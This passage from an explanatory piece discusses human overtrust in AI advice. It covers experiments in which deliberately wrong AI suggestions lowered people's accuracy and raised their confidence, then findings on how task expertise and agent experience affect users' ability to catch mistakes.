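People can also be misled when the right answer exists. Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, according to TecnoAndroid. The participants answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know, but some saw AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. Those who saw the suggestions admitted much less often that they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little.

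These experiments show overtrust more clearly than the analysts' trial does, but they can't measure how well people tell good advice from bad, because the suggestions were always wrong. A participant who rejected everything the AI offered would have looked perfectly calibrated. The participants also didn't have hundreds of sessions to learn where the tool tends to fail.

In its report on expertise, Anthropic found that people who knew more about the task succeeded more often, although experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. Someone who knows what a correct result looks like can catch an error on their first day with the agent. If such knowledge matters most, an experienced user's session on unfamiliar work may be riskier than that of a specialist who is new to the agent but knows the task.

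The closest result on experience with Claude is the earlier finding that long-standing chat users succeed about 5 percentage points more often. They may catch more mistakes, or they may write better requests and have fewer mistakes to catch. Fewer mistakes would justify more delegation even if users hadn't become better at spotting them. But in the survey of 203 developers, those who granted agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, which gives some reason to worry.
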